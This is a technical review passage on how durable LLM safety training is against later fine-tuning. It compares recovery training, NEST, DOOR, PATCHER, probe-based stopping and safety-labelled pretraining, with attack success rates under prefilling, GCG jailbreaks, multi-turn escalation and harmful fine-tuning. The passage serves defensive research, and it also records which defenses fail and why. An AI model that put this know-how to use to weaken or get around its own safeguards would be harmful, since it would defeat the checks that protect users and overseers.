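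One check that requires no training is to score refusals and harmful replies to a few hundred new harmful requests, using the reward model in the same number format as in training. Pairs with small margins deserve the closest look because quantization reverses those first. If the harmful reply scores higher, the reward target is wrong. If the refusal scores clearly higher and the trained policy still complies, the fault more likely lies in the optimization, such as too few steps, an inaccurate critic, or refusals so rare that the policy never sampled one. If the policy refuses at first but complies after prefilling or further fine-tuning, the refusals are fragile.

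A bad reward model can also produce behavior that looks shallow. A small reward model might score answers mostly on whether they open with an apology, and the policy would then learn to apologize and comply anyway. The check should therefore include answers that apologize before giving harmful instructions, and answers that start to comply and then stop. A reward model that scores the first kind higher will teach the policy to optimize its openings, whether PPO trains all the weights or only a rank-1 update.

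## What makes safety harder to undo, and what it costs

The controlled tests do not settle whether PPO's refusals last longer than DPO's, but researchers have changed other parts of safety training and measured how long refusals last. If new data or a new loss makes refusals from SFT or DPO much more durable, a team can get that durability without paying for full RLHF.

### Practicing recovery from a harmful opening

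After tracing shallow safety to the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues tried to deepen it. They prepared 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model learns to break off partway through the harmful answer and refuse, by minimizing

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

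Here $k$ is the number of tokens of the harmful answer that come before the refusal. Half the time it is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is from 1 to 100. The second term keeps the model's behavior stable by training it on harmless instructions $x'$ with its earlier answers $y'$. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat. With five prefilled tokens, ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a particular model comply. ASR on AdvBench, averaged over the three most successful of ten runs per model, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, so an attacker who adapts to the model still succeeds about a fifth of the time.

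The added training is one short SFT run. The next table shows ASR after later fine-tuning of all the weights, with and without warmup. Warmup raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates.

| Later training data | Original | Original, warmup | Recovery-trained | Recovery-trained, warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| SAMSum (dialogues to summarize) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
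| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| School math | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

On SAMSum and database queries, warmup alone protected the original model nearly as well as recovery training did. This may be because warmup shrinks the first updates. Qi and colleagues' analysis suggests that these are unusually large because a chat model assigns high probability to a stock phrase at the start of harmless answers, while task data often starts with the answer itself. In one run on SAMSum, ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten updates, and only to 25.5% after more than 600. Warmup did nothing against harmful data, where recovery training helped but still left more than half the requests successful.

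A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can go further and restrict the updates themselves. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's usual gradient by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the original safe model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as a token becomes more likely than it was. For the second to fifth tokens, $\beta_t$ was 2, so the weight falls to 0.24 once a token's probability has grown 2.7-fold. For tokens after the fifth, $\beta_t$ was 0.1 and the weight is still 0.95 at that point.

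With warmup, this constraint held ASR after harmful fine-tuning to 4.6%, compared with 89.4% for warmup alone. On SAMSum it added little (3.2% against 3.8%). The constraint requires a second, frozen model in memory, and models fine-tuned with it on school math solved 37.4% of test problems instead of about 42%. It doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights and can choose the training code.

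### Depth in the answer and durability in the weights

A model can learn to recover from long harmful openings and then lose that ability after very little further training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 9B model trained on recovery examples. When they prefilled 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused within the next 50 tokens about 90% of the time. After 50 LoRA updates on Alpaca, that rate fell to 10%.

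This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' result on SAMSum, because they tested plain requests, while the Gemma test used answers with prefilled openings. The original Gemma rarely recovered from openings this long, so the 50 updates removed most of what recovery training had added. The updates may have weakened refusals of plain requests much less.

Depth and durability both concern the probability $\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})$ that the model refuses after $k$ harmful tokens. Safety is deep if this probability stays high as $k$ grows, and durable if it stays high as the weights $\theta$ change. Recovery examples train the model to refuse at many values of $k$, but only near one set of weights.

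*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, could even leave a model less safe. The researchers trained three base models on several kinds of refusals, with and without harmful openings, then fine-tuned every model on 10,000 harmless instructions. In eight of nine comparisons, the version trained with harmful openings ended up more harmful. Llama-3-8B, trained on refusals that a chat model had written, gave harmful answers to 68.7% of AdvBench requests after the later training, compared with 83.3% when the refusals had harmful openings.

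Most of that gap existed before the later training, when the rates were 37.7% and 76.0%. The version with openings therefore lost fewer points but was less safe throughout. The researchers suggest that putting unsafe text before a refusal can lead a model to generate such text. Qi and colleagues' loss should avoid this because it trains the model only on the refusal, not the opening. Implementation details may therefore matter a good deal.

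*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a defense that can stop a harmful answer even if the model doesn't refuse. At regular intervals during an answer, the software inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A linear probe reads the model's internal signals at those tokens and stops the answer if they indicate harm. After 1,000 harmless updates, the probe still caught more than 99% of the answers with 100-token prefills. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% on Gemma. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory.

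This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that models still recognize harm when their refusals fade. The probe is cheap enough for any team that hosts its own model, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls the software can switch it off.

### Better refusals and better-chosen safety data

The content of a model's refusals affects how safe it remains. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to a set of harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argue that such stock refusals are outliers among a model's responses, easy to learn and easy to overwrite. On a small batch of harmful requests, training toward a fixed refusal produced a gradient in the output layer eight times as large as the gradient from training toward answers written for each request. Training toward an unrelated fixed sentence produced a gradient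 almost as large as the fixed refusal did.

Their method, NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets), replaces stock refusals with a chat model's explanations of why each request is harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench after safety training and again after the 10,000 harmless instructions.

| Refusals used in SFT | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
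| Fixed sentences | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| A chat model's usual answers | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| NEST | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST gave the safest model in every column, but it required generating 1,000 new refusals. It didn't consistently slow the loss of safety. The rate of harmful answers rose by more points with NEST than with a chat model's usual answers in Qwen and Mistral, and by fewer in Llama. NEST's advantage came largely from a safer start, and all three models still ended up answering most requests harmfully.

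The researchers also built a version of NEST for DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from the model itself and scored them with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm. For each prompt, they then paired a safe, helpful answer with a harmful or unhelpful one. They compared this version with DPO on ready-made pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Model | DPO, ready-made pairs | DPO, NEST pairs |
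|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |

NEST gives DPO two features of PPO, the model's own answers and learned reward models, so its results bear on the comparison with full RLHF. The final rate fell by only 2 to 4 points. This is only a partial test, because NEST samples once at the start, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the model changes. Still, it gives little reason to expect on-policy data alone to make refusals last. NEST also takes a lot of computation for such a small gain, since with 10,000 prompts it has to generate and score up to half a million answers.

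Developers can also choose safety data by comparing it with the data they expect to be used in later fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, the researchers ranked safety examples by how closely the model's internal signals for them matched its signals for the later training data. They trained Llama 2 base models on the most similar, least similar or randomly chosen examples, along with ordinary instructions.

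The least similar examples usually gave the most durable refusals. After safety training on the 5,000 least similar examples and later training on SAMSum, the 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 70.0% of requests, compared with 80.3% for the 5,000 most similar. But using all 7,774 examples lowered the rate to 53.3%, which is a reason not to discard safety data just to make the rest less similar. The order also reversed in one harmful fine-tuning test on the smaller model, where the rate was 69.7% with the 5,000 least similar examples and 67.0% with the most similar.

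The method also requires knowing what the later data will be. A team that runs the later fine-tuning itself knows this, but it can use a simpler method from the same study and mix safety examples into the training data. When safety examples made up 3% of the SAMSum training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 2.7%. With Alpaca, the same share reduced the rate from 32.3% to 21.7%. Adding these examples takes almost no extra work and helped far more than choosing examples by similarity.

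### New losses and optimizers

Some proposals keep the data much as it is and change how training uses it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, start from the fact that DPO slows down once the refusal has gained enough on the harmful answer, even if the refusal itself has hardly become more likely. Their alternative, called DOOR, gives each answer its own term:

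$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,h_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal $y_s$ after part of the harmful answer $h$, as in recovery training. The second makes the harmful answer less likely and weakens as that answer becomes rare. Like DPO, DOOR needs one trained and one frozen model, so it should fit on similar hardware. A weighted version, W-DOOR, also uses a separately trained model, such as one trained with DPO, to identify the words that matter most for refusing and give them more weight.

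| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SFT on recovery examples | 7.1% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Plain SFT on recovery examples was enough to produce most of DOOR's lead over DPO on prefilling. No method helped Llama much in the multi-turn test, where an attacker moves gradually from harmless topics to harmful ones. DOOR also resisted two automated jailbreak searches better than DPO did. But Zhao and colleagues didn't fine-tune the defended models further in their main experiments, so the results measure the depth of safety but not its durability.

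The choice of optimizer can make refusals less sensitive to another kind of disturbance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 ordinary steps of extra safety training, followed by ten steps of zeroth-order optimization. This method estimates a gradient from the loss at two nearby points, without computing derivatives:

$$\hat g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

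Here $v$ is a random direction in weight space, $f$ is the safety loss, and $\beta$ sets how far apart the two points are. Because each step uses the loss at shifted weights, the method favors solutions where small shifts raise the loss only slightly.

The benefit appeared when the researchers compressed the model. When both weights and activations were in 4 bits, Llama Guard marked 37.0% of the original model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. The 100 ordinary steps lowered this to 25.0%, and the ten zeroth-order steps that followed lowered it to 17.7%. Using ten more ordinary steps instead helped less on average. The zeroth-order stage took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary stage, and used about a third as much peak memory.

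That is a worthwhile trade-off for a team that plans to release a quantized model. But it isn't evidence that the safety is durable, because the main tests covered only quantization and random noise. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can drift into the few directions on which refusals depend, while random noise barely affects them.

### Rehearsing the attack

A more direct approach is to simulate harmful fine-tuning while the model is still learning to refuse. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces such a method, PATCHER. It makes a copy of the model, trains the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps, and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the original model to minimize

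$$\tfrac12\,L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the SFT loss on safe answers. The model thus learns weights that still refuse after the attack's change has been added. PATCHER then simulates a new attack and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. Earlier defenses computed a new attack for every training step, which made long attacks unaffordable. Reusing $\delta$ makes them practical, and their length matters, because simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection.

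The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the developer's own safety training. The attacker trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. The table shows ASR on AdvBench afterward.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | SFT on the safety data | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

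PATCHER's simulated attacks also drew on BeaverTails, though on different examples. Its protection was strongest against attacks using that dataset and nearly vanished on AdvBench when the attacker used the Toxic-DPO dataset for SFT. On HEx-PHI, PATCHER did better against Toxic-DPO (57.3% versus 71.1%). Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

PATCHER took 2.25 hours and used 44 GB of memory, compared with 1.00 hour and 35 GB for SFT. A parallel version took 1.55 hours but used 91 GB. PPO with four models of this size would need 54 GB before activations, by the earlier count. Of the fine-tuning methods here, PATCHER needs the most computing resources relative to plain SFT, but a team with one large GPU could still run it.

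The rehearsal also cut the success rate of GCG jailbreak prompts from 53.5% to 15.0%, although an attacker using another language model to rewrite requests still succeeded 53.5% of the time. Training for durability can therefore also improve resistance to jailbreaks, even though recovery training for depth added little durability on Gemma.

### Starting during pretraining

Developers who train models from scratch can intervene earlier, usually by filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data. But Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Safe Data* how a model can acquire harmful abilities from harmless text. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked how to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

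Small models trained without harmful statements of this kind could still infer them. After harmless fine-tuning, they answered 43.2% of harmful requests. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Safety Reflection Pretraining, the researchers' own method, adds a short label after every passage of the training text to mark it as safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the text, so the model learns to stop after producing something harmful. Models trained with this method and the same filtered data answered only 2.2% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, and they answered 75.0% of safe questions correctly.

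The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text with such labels. It resisted prefilling, GCG, and harmless and harmful fine-tuning better than a model trained without the labels. They also added the labels during SFT, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The drug experiment gives clearer evidence that filtering can fall short, but its setting was much simpler than ordinary language.

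Training the larger model takes about $10^{21}$ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 2,300 hours on one A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed, not counting the work of labeling the text. A team that starts from a downloaded model can't change its pretraining. Li and colleagues also assume that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's service, so their tests don't cover attackers who have the weights and can alter how the model runs.

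### Defenses in other people's tests

Defenses often look weaker when other groups test them. Recovery training did well in Qi and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, but poorly in the prefilling test on Gemma and in most of the NEST comparisons. The PATCHER study tested three earlier defenses against fine-tuning. After the BeaverTails attack, the attack success rate was 56.0% for ordinary SFT, 57.4% for Booster, 72.6% for Vaccine and 91.2% for TAR. TAR, like PATCHER, simulates attacks of many steps, so simulating them doesn't alone guarantee protection.

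These tests are not fully independent because the researchers were promoting their own methods and may have tuned the rival ones less carefully. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* cites a 2025 study of safeguard durability to support the point that earlier defenses weren't thoroughly tested against full-parameter attacks. Scores for the methods in this section also can't be ranked against one another, because the methods don't share a benchmark and each group chose its own models, later training and judge.

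Few of the main results involve an attacker who adapts to the defense. Qi and colleagues searched for jailbreaks against each defended model, but used standard recipes for harmful fine-tuning. NEST was tested only with harmless later training. The PATCHER study lists adaptive attacks among its additional tests, but in its main comparison the attacker used the same learning rate as the simulated attacks. A real attacker would try several learning rates, and Kim and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects how much fine-tuning reduces safety.

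None of the gains required PPO. A team that controls the later fine-tuning can add warmup and a few percent of safety examples with almost no extra compute, and these preserved safety during fine-tuning on harmless data better than most of the elaborate methods did. A team that releases its weights can't rely on either. It can write refusals specific to each request, which leaves the model somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning, or use PATCHER, which takes about twice the compute of SFT and helps most against attacks similar to those simulated in its training. None of these studies added the same improvements to PPO, so it is unknown whether full RLHF would gain more from them than SFT and DPO do.
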